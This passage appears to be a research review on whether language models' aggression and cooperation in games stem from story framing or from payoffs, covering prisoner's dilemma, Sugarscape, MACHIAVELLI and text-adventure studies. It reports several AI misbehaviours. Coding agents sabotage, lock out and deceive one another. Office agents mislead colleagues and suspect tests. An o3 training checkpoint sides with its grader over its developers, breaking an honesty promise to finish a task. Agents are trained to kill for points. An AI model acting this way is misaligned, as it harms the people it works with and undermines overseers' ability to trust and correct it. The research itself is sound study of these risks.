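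In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read cooperation rates off Lorè and Heydari's published charts for two of the stories, the executives and the friends, and ran no new trials. Their figures for the two games with the clearest incentives make a small experiment with two factors, game and story.

| Model | Dilemma, executives | Dilemma, friends | Delight, executives | Delight, friends |
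|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 32.3% | 19.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3.3% | 91.3% | 86.0% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 resembles the invented model. The friends story raised its cooperation by about 24 points in either game, and the friendlier payoffs raised it by about 11 points in either story. For GPT-4, the story and the payoffs each had an average effect of about 50 points, but the effect of each depended strongly on the other. GPT-4 did exactly what the payoffs favoured when it played an executive, but as a friend it cooperated almost every time, even when defecting had the higher payoff. LLaMa-2 showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

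The rates are approximate because they come from charts. When Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues shrink every effect by 30%, the friends story still raises cooperation by an average of 30.7 points across all four games, but they chose the 30% arbitrarily, so this adds little. The choice of story matters more, because the friends story was among the most influential for every model, and GPT-4 played the other four stories in much the same way. The table therefore shows how large a story effect can be, and a typical one is probably smaller.

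#### People respond to stories too

People also respond to the way a game is described, so GPT-4 did not necessarily learn from fiction how friends behave. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, in which people cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. Players can take such a name as a hint about what the others will do and what counts as reasonable behaviour.

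A story can also change how a model interprets its task. The friends in Lorè and Heydari's story were "trying to reach a compromise", so a model that cooperated may simply have been following instructions. GPT-4's explanations for this story stressed the long-term value of the friendship, which contradicted the description of the game.

The main objection to using such experiments as evidence for the genre explanation is that sensitivity to story does not show that fiction in the training data caused the behaviour. Researchers can narrow the possible explanations by stating the same objective in every version and asking the model, in separate runs, what it expects the other player to do. If the story still changes the model's moves but not its expectations, the genre explanation becomes more plausible. Even then, the link to particular training texts would need separate evidence.

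### Thousands of generated scenarios

Five fixed stories are a small sample. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had Llama 3.3 write 100 short scenarios for each of 60 combinations of topic, world (real or imaginary) and relationship (allies, enemies or neutral). All the scenarios were meant to describe the same prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 then chose whether to cooperate or defect in each scenario.

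GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44% of the time. Llama cooperated in 75% of scenarios about global politics in the 21st century but in only 26% of those about sport. GPT-4o's average cooperation was 59% in both real and imaginary worlds, but in scenarios about allies in fifth-century politics, it fell from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one. Each model saw every scenario twice, with the labels A and B swapped. The swap changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o, even though the story was the same.

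Robinson and Burden wanted realistic scenarios, so they told Llama not to state the payoffs as numbers. In one example, the head of the International Monetary Fund chooses between strict and flexible loan conditions, and one possible outcome is that the World Bank gains "a short-term reputation boost". A model might value this at much less than 5 points. The stories therefore probably changed how the models valued the payoffs, which makes the experiment a weaker test than it first appears.

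Some evidence counts against this reading, since choices varied just as much between scenarios in which the models explicitly recognised a prisoner's dilemma. But a model can recognise the type of game and still misjudge how much each outcome is worth. Robinson and Burden say their analysis does not show why the choices varied, though they suspect the training data and training on human feedback. Printing the payoffs would remove the ambiguity, but *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that visible payoffs push models toward self-interested play.

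### Three investigations with one structure

In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games about an investigation, keeping the structure of the whole game fixed and changing the story. A student on a tropical island looks for the cause of a disease outbreak in one game, a support engineer traces a fault in a company's computers in another, and a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion in the third.

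Each game has four stages, six locations and the same four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test and moving. A player can use each source of information only once per stage. Between stages, the program clears the context and passes on only the model's last answer, so that early luck does not build up.

Wang and colleagues also gave each player one of ten personas based on learning styles, such as someone who prefers conversation or someone who reads slowly and carefully. Three models (LLaMA-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) played seven scenarios of each game three times with every persona, for 1,890 sessions in total. The table shows how GPT-4o divided its actions, and the actions not listed were moves between locations.

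| GPT-4o's actions | Disease outbreak | Computer fault | Mansion theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Testing | 6% | 7% | 19% |

The other two models followed the same pattern: they talked most in the outbreak, read most in the computer game and tested most in the mansion. For these three actions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance as the persona did. A classifier given only summary measures of a session's behaviour identified the game at least 99.7% of the time, but the persona only 25% to 41%.

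The study measured reading, talking and testing, not violence. It combined different stories with different personas but kept the payoffs the same, so it cannot show whether story matters more than reward. The ratio of 5 to 31 also depends on the choice of personas. These were learning styles, which are mild, and a persona such as "ruthless mercenary" might have changed behaviour much more.

#### Where the habits come from

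Wang and colleagues call these tendencies "narrative priors" and attribute them to pretraining. Medical texts often describe consultations, texts about computers refer to documentation, and crime stories feature forensic tests. The researchers did not examine any training data, so their evidence is indirect.

They argue first that the habits were not a sensible strategy, because in two of the three stories the favoured action was associated with failure more often than success. The exception was the computer game, where reading correlated positively with success (0.32 to 0.35). In the outbreak, talking correlated negatively with success for GPT-4o (−0.29) and GPT-OSS (−0.13, not statistically significant), but positively for LLaMA (0.18). In the mansion, testing correlated negatively with success for GPT-OSS (−0.25) and LLaMA (−0.14), and hardly at all for GPT-4o (0.04).

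These correlations are small and mixed, and they do not show that the habits caused the failures. A player may talk to more people because it is stuck. A player can also adopt a harmful habit in pursuit of a goal. For example, a detective who wants to catch the thief will run too many forensic tests if he wrongly believes that they are the way to do it.

The second argument is a prediction that Wang and colleagues made before running a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector. They expected GPT-4o to talk more than its average in the first three games, because texts about cooking often involve people working together. Talking made up 21.3% of its actions, compared with an average of 17.7%. But this was an easy test, because the computer game had so little talking that it pulled the average below both of the other original games.

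The third argument is more convincing. To test whether GPT-4o talked a lot in the outbreak because of the verb "talk" rather than the medical story, Wang and colleagues replaced the verbs with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA and ran 21 more sessions. Talking in the outbreak rose from 31% to 52%, and reading in the computer game stayed at about 59%. Testing in the mansion rose from 18% to 32%, although with seven sessions per game this rise could be chance (p = 0.27). GPT-4o kept these habits without the verbs, so they probably came from the rest of the story.

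A researcher could use the same technique to study aggression by replacing the words "attack and kill" in the Sugarscape prompt with a code and describing only the action's effects on each agent's energy. If models still chose the coded action more often in a survival story than in a neutral one, those words could not be the reason.

#### Orders and concrete words

The story still affected GPT-4o's actions when the model had explicit orders. Wang and colleagues told it to devote at least 60% of its actions to one activity, either reading, talking or testing. The required activity became more common in eight of nine cases, but its share still differed between games by 17 to 27 percentage points. In the mansion, an order to run more tests had no effect, perhaps because the rules allowed each test only once per stage. The researchers instead say that the story had already pushed testing to its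 limit, but tests made up less than a fifth of the actions there.

Personas produced the most consistent behaviour across games when their descriptions named a concrete action. When Wang and colleagues took a persona that "prefers learning through conversation and discussion" and rewrote it in abstract language, with phrases like "dialogic sense-making", the correlation of its behaviour across games fell from 0.22 to 0.01. By analogy, a prompt that calls a player ruthless might lead to attacks in one story and hard bargaining in another, while a prompt that mentions killing might lead to attacks in both.

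### Bedtime stories before a game of sharing

A story can affect play even when it is not about the game. In an experiment by Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, four copies of Llama 3.1 70B played five rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally. An agent that gave t tokens therefore earned

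π = 10 − t + 1.5 × (total given by all four) / 4

An agent gets back only 0.375 of each token it gives, so keeping everything is its best choice in a single round. But if all four agents give everything, each ends the round with 15 tokens instead of 10.

Before the first round, the agents read a prompt that began "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story" and said their mother had read it to them every night. Eight of the stories were about cooperation and two were nonsense. Other groups got either no story or an instruction to maximise their own reward. Großmann and colleagues ran 100 games for each version.

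Agents without a story gave 55% of their tokens, and those told to maximise their own reward gave 48%. Agents given the cooperation stories gave between 71% and 96%. But the nonsense stories also raised giving, to 66% and 72%, and the higher figure matched the result for a summary of the *Odyssey*. Part of the effect must therefore come from something other than the story's theme. The mention of a mother may have made the agents kinder. The prompt also told the agents that the story influenced them, which is close to an instruction to act it out.

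The agents still responded to how the other players behaved. When Großmann and colleagues replaced one of the four agents with a program that never gave anything, agents with the most effective story cut their giving from 96% to 61%, while agents without a story went from 55% to 49%. The gap shrank from 41 points to 12, so a single partner that never gave removed most of the story's effect.

In another version, each agent drew its story at random. Agents told to maximise their own reward earned the most, about 91 tokens on average over five rounds, compared with about 64 for agents given the most cooperative story. Großmann and colleagues call this a reversal of the story effect, but only the earnings reversed. Under these rules, an agent that gives less than the others in its group always earns more than they do, so the stories may have influenced how much agents gave just as strongly as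 before.

A story about treachery or survival would be the important test for aggression, but Großmann and colleagues leave malicious stories to future work. They do mention preliminary results in which agents given stories about self-care played similarly to agents maximising their own reward. They also note that the cooperation stories are full of words about teamwork and may resemble texts in the training data, and they do not claim to know which caused the effect.

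### When formatting matters more than the story

Changing a story always changes the wording, and models can react strongly to changes in wording even when the story stays the same. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They kept the payoffs fixed and described the game in its standard form, in moral terms or in terms of risk. Separately, they presented the same persona in a plain, descriptive or tabular format. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

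| Model | Description of the game | Format of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.3 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain persona and 23.0% with the descriptive one. The researchers intended the two to be equivalent, though the descriptive version may have had connotations that the plain one lacked. Researchers who compare one survival story with one neutral text could easily mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of genre. They need several versions of each story to check whether results differ more between genres than between versions of the same genre. Robinson and Burden's 100 scenarios per combination come closest to this.

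Interaction between models can enlarge such accidents. The same change of persona format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points when it played against simple programs with fixed strategies, and by about three times as much when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other. If one copy becomes a little more hostile, the other may retaliate. Researchers studying how a story affects a single model should therefore start with a scripted opponent.

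*LUDOBENCH* (2026) avoids this feedback by testing single moves, and its moves are closer to aggression. It uses positions from Ludo, a race game in which a player can capture an opponent's piece and send it back to the start. Six models chose moves in identical positions, with and without a statement that an opponent had recently captured one of their pieces. Qwen-Plus changed its move 33% of the time, DeepSeek-Chat 20%, and the other four models between 0% and 6%.

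A changed move was not necessarily revenge, and a model may sometimes change its move when it sees the same prompt twice. The models Scout and Gemma made the retaliatory move in 81% to 88% of cases with or without the grudge, probably because it was often a good move anyway. For most of the models, then, a reason for revenge made little difference to their moves when the board position stayed the same.

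### Models that notice the scenario is constructed

A model may also detect that the starving neighbour or the stolen diamond is part of an invented scenario, and then do what it infers the writer wants. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, looked for this kind of suspicion in a simulated office, where AI agents acting for four employees had to divide up tasks on Slack. Two of the employees had privately refused to work with a colleague called Bob. When the other agents asked why, the agents for these two could mislead them, reveal the secret, decline to explain or give in.

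Taraz and colleagues used language models as judges to search the written reasoning of 350 agents running on seven open-weight models. The judges found 3,768 sentences that seemed to express suspicion, but 62% of these accurately described the agents' situation, for example by noting that a colleague's messages came from an AI agent. After excluding those sentences, the researchers counted 90 agents (26%) that treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed. Of these, 71 ran on two DeepSeek models, on which about 70% of agents showed such suspicion. On each of the other models, no more than 18% did.

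Some agents then guessed the purpose of the scenario. One wrote, "The test probably wants me to: NOT reveal the Bob reason publicly." The agent was using the scenario as a clue to its instructions, which is an unusually explicit example of the problem with story frames.

Suspicion did not seem to change behaviour much. Among the agents acting for the two employees with a secret, 83% of the 41 that suspected a test made false or misleading statements, compared with 74% of the 89 that showed no awareness of one. With groups this small, chance could easily explain the difference. The DeepSeek agents also account for most of the difference, and they deceived at similar rates whether or not they were suspicious. Taraz and colleagues conclude that a large effect is unlikely but a modest one remains possible.

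This evidence applies only loosely to aggression in text games. It concerns deception, and an agent that didn't write down its suspicions would count as unaware. An office chat is also far more believable than a grid of food squares or a war between countries called Red and Purple, which almost any model could recognise as a game. To measure the effect of that recognition, researchers could add a third factor to the two-factor design by randomly telling the model that the events are real, that they are part of a game, or neither.

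## Experiments that change what aggression earns

The two-factor design varies both the story and the payoffs, but few researchers have given language models the same survival story with different rewards for killing. Most of the evidence is less direct, and some of it concerns milder behaviour, such as keeping money out of a shared pool. The best support for the goal explanation still comes from this indirect evidence.

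### Attacks by agents with more sugar

In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues (2026) built a version of Sugarscape in which the richer agent wins a fight. Fifty agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, started on a grid whose cells grew sugar, and an agent that ran out of sugar died. Agents could move, stay, reproduce or attack a neighbour. In a fight, the program added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's sugar, and the agent with the higher total won. The random number could therefore change the result only when the two agents had nearly equal amounts of sugar. The winner took all the loser's sugar, and the loser died.

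The agents knew what the winner gained and that the loser died, but not how the program picked the winner. They also could not see how much sugar their neighbours had.

After 135 runs, the researchers worked out when an agent with full information would have attacked. The expected gain from an attack is

G = P(win) × (neighbour's sugar) − P(lose) × (own sugar)

The paper calls an attack rational if G is greater than the sugar on the best free cell in view. For the agent with 40 units, G is 25, so it should attack unless it can see a free cell with at least 25 units. For its neighbour, G is −25.

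The agents had about 376,000 opportunities to attack. They took 1.41% of the rational ones and 1.03% of the others. Agents that were more than 100 units richer than their neighbour attacked 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for agents that were 5 to 10 units poorer. Attackers won 58.5% of their fights, whereas blind attacks would have won about half.

Moroni and colleagues call this "emergent combat rationality". The effect is small, and the way they counted opportunities to attack may explain part of it. They counted every step on which an agent had a neighbour within reach, including steps when the agent was walking to a distant cell and the program did not consult the model. Older agents, which had usually saved the most sugar, stood still more often, so the model had more chances to order an attack for them. As a share of the model's decisions, attacks fell with age, from 5–6% among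 young agents to about 2% among those that had survived more than 75 steps.

Story conventions could also explain the pattern. Each agent knew its own sugar, and in fiction the strong often rob the weak. Desperate characters also attack, which could explain why the attack rate rose again, to 1.5%, among agents more than 100 units poorer than their neighbour, even though these agents were certain to lose. The prompt also listed recent events, so an agent that had won a fight was richer and could read about its victory. If it attacked again, it may have learned that attacking works, or it may have been continuing a story about a successful killer.

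One result suggests that the model did not just act out its prompt. Each agent had a "gene" between −1 and 1, and the prompt said that a greater difference between two agents' genes made them more aggressive toward each other. This difference explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks. Yet the agents attacked neighbours with genes near −1 more often than neighbours with genes near +1 (2.0% against 1.4%), even though the former were harder to beat. Moroni and colleagues suspect that the model associates negative numbers with threat, which would make this preference a habit of language rather than a strategy.

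A cleaner test would reverse the rule so that the poorer agent wins, and state this in the prompt. An agent acting to gain sugar would then attack when it was poor, while an agent following the convention would still attack when it was rich.

### Text games that award points

Pan and colleagues released the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023 to measure how much harm agents do in pursuit of points. It consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, and in each scene the player picks an action from a list. Labels on every action record the points it earns and whether it involves harms such as killing, stealing or deception. Other labels track the power the player gains and any loss of other characters' well-being.

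Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, reran the benchmark on ten of its games, chosen because they covered the widest range of harms. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to score points in each game. The agent reads the scene with a small language model and estimates how many points each action will eventually bring, rather than predicting how the story continues. The table compares it with other players. The three harm columns show each player's harmful actions as a percentage of the number taken by a player that chooses at random.

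| Player | Points | Killing | Physical harm | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 180 | 142 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 102 | 113 | 98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 81 | 101 | 107 |
| Llama 2 7B, told to be ethical | 12.4 | 77 | 95 | 108 |

Training for points multiplied the score by about 2.5 and raised killing by 62%. An agent can therefore learn to kill from rewards alone, even if it has no tendency to continue stories in the usual way. Genre still had an indirect influence, because the games' writers decided which actions earned points. Every kind of harm increased, by amounts ranging from 30% for spying to 97% for trespassing. Since the benchmark counts harms over a whole playthrough, part of the increase may only mean that agents with higher scores played longer or more eventful games.

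The agent with a penalty comes close to the experiment that the goal explanation calls for, because the stories stayed the same while the value of harm changed. During training, a classifier judged whether each action was harmful, and the program lowered the estimated value of those that were:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if action a in scene s is harmful

Q is the agent's estimate of future points and λ is the size of the penalty. Killing fell almost to the random rate while the score dropped by only 7%, so most of the extra killing was evidently not needed to score well.

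Mujtaba and colleagues also tried correcting the trained agent during play, without retraining it, by giving the agent and a harm-avoiding classifier equal weight in choosing actions. This reduced killing to about the same level, but the average score across versions that targeted different harms was only 15.6. Correcting the agent's choices during play mostly makes it worse at the game, whereas training under a penalty gives it time to find another way to score points.

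These agents are a poor model of a chatbot in a survival game because they learned each game by playing it many times. No one tested whether a trained agent would adjust when told about new payoffs. Llama 2, which played from general training, killed less often than the random player despite the adventure setting. This is only weak evidence against a simple genre explanation, because Llama 2 scored little better than chance.

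### Payoffs in prose and payoffs in numbers

*GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 scenarios about AI risks, each built on one of six classic games. In one scenario, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The scenario describes the four outcomes in words, and their ranking matches the prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons.

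The researchers then added numerical payoffs to the story. They measured how often 14 models chose an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and how often they chose the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, equilibrium choices rose by 7.7 percentage points and choices for the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 points. Choices for the highest total payoff fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, hardly changed in GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and rose in Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers removed the story and left only the numbers, models chose the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

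The numbers did not change what any choice earned, though the result looks like evidence of a goal that the story had suppressed. Adding them may have made the incentives easier to compare, or it may have made the prompt look like another genre, the game theory textbook exercise, in which the correct answer is to defect.

A later part of the study is harder to explain this way. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other. Going straight is the best reply to a driver who swerves, but if both go straight, they crash, the worst outcome for both. The researchers added text in which the players exchanged messages or signed contracts before choosing, hoping to make play safer. But models that learned the other side would swerve often went straight. Because both sides reasoned this way, crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

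These models became more aggressive when assured that the other driver would yield, as a model choosing the best reply would. A model following the tone of the text should have become gentler, because the assurance sounds like the start of a peaceful ending. Of the experiments on language models covered here, this one most clearly supports the goal explanation, although the aggressive choice was a single move in a described dilemma rather than an attack in a game the model had been playing.

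### The same game in different units

If a model's choices depend only on its payoffs, multiplying all of them by the same number should make no difference. Choosing two years in prison over six shortens the sentence by the same ratio as choosing 20 over 60. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma about a criminal interrogation. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and told the models to keep their total penalty low.

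Five models each played 2,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves, in five languages. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of cooperation across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

All five models changed their behavior by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary.

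One possible defense of the goal explanation is that the models cared about something besides the penalties. A model with a fixed dislike of betraying its partner, for example, should cooperate more when the penalties are tiny, because the dislike would outweigh them. Qwen fits this account, since it became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew, but Grok and GPT became more cooperative. Han and colleagues found most of the change at the low end of the scale, where the penalties were decimals, and they could not separate the effect of the numbers' size from the effect of how they are written. A model may associate a penalty of 0.06 with different kinds of text from a penalty of 6.

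Instructions about character also had strange effects. Each player's prompt said either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At every scale, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish. Gemini and Claude did so only when the penalties were tiny. The researchers do not offer a cause. It may be the setting, because a "cooperative" suspect in an interrogation is someone who talks to the police. If so, the story changed what the instruction meant, even though the two options had neutral names.

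Results cannot be compared cleanly across languages, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but asked the players to maximise a reward. This flaw does not affect comparisons between scales within a language. The experiment makes it difficult to treat any of these models as consistently maximising its stated payoffs. Raising the reward for an attack from 1 unit to 100 would change both the incentive and the size of the numbers in the prompt, so a researcher would need a condition that multiplies every payoff by the same factor to separate the two effects.

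### Reasoning models that keep their tokens

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers might make models more responsive to payoffs. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way, such as OpenAI's o1 series, with older models in a public goods game like the one that followed the bedtime stories. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven shared one pool, a player got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it gave.

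Players also chose between two groups each round. In one, members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. The prompt described the rules but gave the players no goal.

The researchers called a player a free-rider if it gave 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini did so in 69% of cases and o1-preview in 51%. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 never did. In its reasoning, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff", though nobody had asked it to maximise anything.

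Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then retold the game in a narrative prompt and tested o1-mini and Llama again. Much as before, o1-mini defected and Llama cooperated. The goal explanation predicts this result, because the story changed but the payoffs did not. Changing some of the game's numbers also had little effect. o1-mini may still have been responding to the payoffs, because keeping every token remains the best choice for a single player as long as the multiplier is smaller than the number of players.

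Self-interested play earned o1-mini about 40 tokens per round, compared with 48 for GPT-4o, because its partners were copies of itself that played the same way. Not all the reasoning models did this. OpenAI's o3-mini never free-rode at its medium setting and gave about 11 tokens on average. The researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and of o3-mini at its highest setting, so those figures are much less certain than o1-mini's, which come from five runs. Training for reasoning can go together with free-riding, but the comparison does not show that one causes the other, since o1-mini and GPT-4o differ in other ways too. Free-riding is also much less aggressive than killing a neighbour, because it harms others only by withholding help.

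### Coding agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes open conflict between agents outside any game. The company gave three copies of the same Claude model control over one piece of software and told each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Only one could succeed, because each rewrite replaced the work of the others. The agents had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

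All the models soon treated the others' interference as deliberate. They undid one another's work, protected their own, and disguised what they were doing. In many episodes, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. In other episodes, all but one agent gave up.

Nothing in the task resembled a survival story. The agents had a work order and an obstacle, and the sabotage removed the obstacle, so the goal explanation fits well. Anthropic built the test after seeing similar behaviour in real use, so the behaviour is less likely to be an artefact of the set-up. Still, the incentives were the same in every episode. A version in which all three agents had orders to use the same language would show how much of the hostility came from their conflicting goals and how much from finding unexplained changes in a shared system.

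In the same conflict, most episodes with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. Agents in successful truces apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly".

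In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which version of the software ran fastest. The agent using the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, so it was still pursuing its goal, but by negotiation instead of sabotage. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their orders to keep the agreement. Whether an agent was aggressive therefore depended on the strength of the incentive, which peaceful options the model thought of, and whether it would let go of an instruction.

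### Training to please a grader

Unlike these comparisons, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) follows a single model as its training proceeds. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an automated grader scores the model's answers. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or what it believed the grader would reward.

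The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made them conflict. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of machine-written documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other copy's described the reverse. The documents left out how AI models behave so that the copies would have no example to imitate.

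Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that a grader rewarded finishing, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled early in the run and rose about 68-fold late in the run. The later version sided with the grader against its developers, and often wrote this in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences about coding style. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

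The model already held the belief when the task began, so the prompt didn't have to state a reward that might make it suspect a test. But training on documents can also change behavior in unintended ways. Both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than they had before this training, probably because the documents contained so much about honesty. The results also come from unfinished versions of one model, not the o3 that OpenAI released.

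The same method would work for aggression in a text game, even though breaking a promise is not aggression. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders of survival games reward the last survivor, and teach another copy that they reward keeping everyone alive. They could then put both copies on a grid with no food. If the copies attacked at widely different rates, the model would be attacking to please a grader rather than to save its energy. Researchers could not discover that motive from the prompt or the rules of the game.

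### Where a model learns to follow incentives

A model that goes straight because the other driver will swerve is choosing its action based on the consequences, at least in that game. It could have learned this from text or from rewards. Its goal can also come from its instructions, as it did for the coding agents.

The MACHIAVELLI agents show that rewards alone can teach killing to an agent that never learned to tell stories, but this doesn't establish that language models learned it that way. The o3 experiment comes closer to showing that, because both versions had the same pretraining and the later one responded much more strongly to beliefs about reward. Even so, reinforcement learning may have strengthened a character the model had already learned in pretraining, such as the clever student who studies the examiner instead of the subject.

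To help separate these possibilities, a base model and its later versions could each play the same survival game twice, once with attackers gaining their victim's energy and once with attackers gaining nothing. If the base model already attacked only when attackers gained energy, it must have learned this from text, and accounts of people playing games to win would be an obvious source to check.

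## Game transcripts and walkthroughs in the training text

Fans of text adventures have long published walkthroughs, which list the moves that win a game, and transcripts, which record a whole session of play. A model trained on them might attack a troll because an attack comes next in the walkthrough, or to get the treasure behind the troll. Models have clearly memorized some of this text, but it is less certain that the text makes them violent.

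### What models remember about old games

In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had language models play 122 text games, including 54 that people wrote for human players. The prompt told the models to finish with the highest score and let them type any short command. While playing Zork, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted that its sword was glowing and reasoned that the danger was "likely something from Zork lore (like a grue)". The game had not mentioned grues, which are monsters that live in the dark, so the model almost certainly knew about them from its training.

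Newer models remember more, or at least make better use of what they remember. On the first move of Zork I, a summary of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included "I know the classic walkthrough". Over five runs of up to 500 moves, GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 85.7% of the game's points, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned all of them.

Models did far worse on Zork only a few months earlier. Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the game, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, reached only about 75 of the 350 points. Gerrits could not rule out that the models had read walkthroughs, but took the low scores as a sign that they had seen few or none. Claude wrote that the game's maze "has a specific solution" and then planned to explore it by trial and error. Gerrits points out that every maze has a solution, so the remark is little evidence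 of whether Claude had read a walkthrough.

A low score is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a walkthrough, because it can know the walkthrough and still fail to follow it. According to Cui and colleagues, earlier models would start a remembered sequence of moves, then get stuck in loops after the first death or unexpected event. GPT-6 Astra recovers and finishes the sequence.

The scores also vary widely between games. Claude Opus 5.5 earned only 11% of the points in Sorcerer, a less famous game from the company that published Zork, although a player following a walkthrough can finish either game within 500 moves. Sorcerer may be harder to play from memory. Researchers also tend to pick games that have walkthroughs, since they need to know what counts as progress. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test of 34 graphical browser games, included only games with a validated walkthrough. Such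 tests therefore favour games that models may have read about.

Memory does not explain everything the best models do. Cui and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra a less documented game called Break-In, with its built-in hints turned off. A cockerel guarded a chicken coop, and the model reasoned that a red hat might pass for a rooster's comb. It put on the hat, and the cockerel let it in.

#### Models that write the transcript themselves

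Several recent Claude models had a habit that seems to fit the genre explanation. After typing a command, they often kept writing the transcript instead of waiting for the game. They invented the game's replies, their own next moves and sometimes an ending, then treated these events as fact. Cui and colleagues found such continuations in 478 of 1,100 responses by Claude Opus 4.8, and its average score in matched games fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. The problem went away when the model had to submit each command through a separate tool, and Claude Opus 5.5 does not have it.

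These were post-trained assistants, so post-training evidently does not stop a model from continuing a document when it should be playing a game. But the models could have learned this behavior from other kinds of dialogue in the training data, and the researchers did not measure whether the invented scenes were violent.

### CALM: learning moves from human players

Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, trained a model directly on transcripts. They took GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on 426 records of people playing 590 text games together. These gave about 223,500 examples, each of which paired a player's move with the text just before it. Training minimised

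loss = −log p(a | c)

where a is the move that the player made and c is the context, meaning the last two descriptions from the game and the move between them. The loss is small when the model gives the player's move a high probability.

The resulting model, CALM, proposes the 30 moves that it considers most likely. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning on the game's points, then estimates how many points each proposal will eventually bring. If Q(o, a) is its estimate for move a given the description o, the agent picks that move with probability

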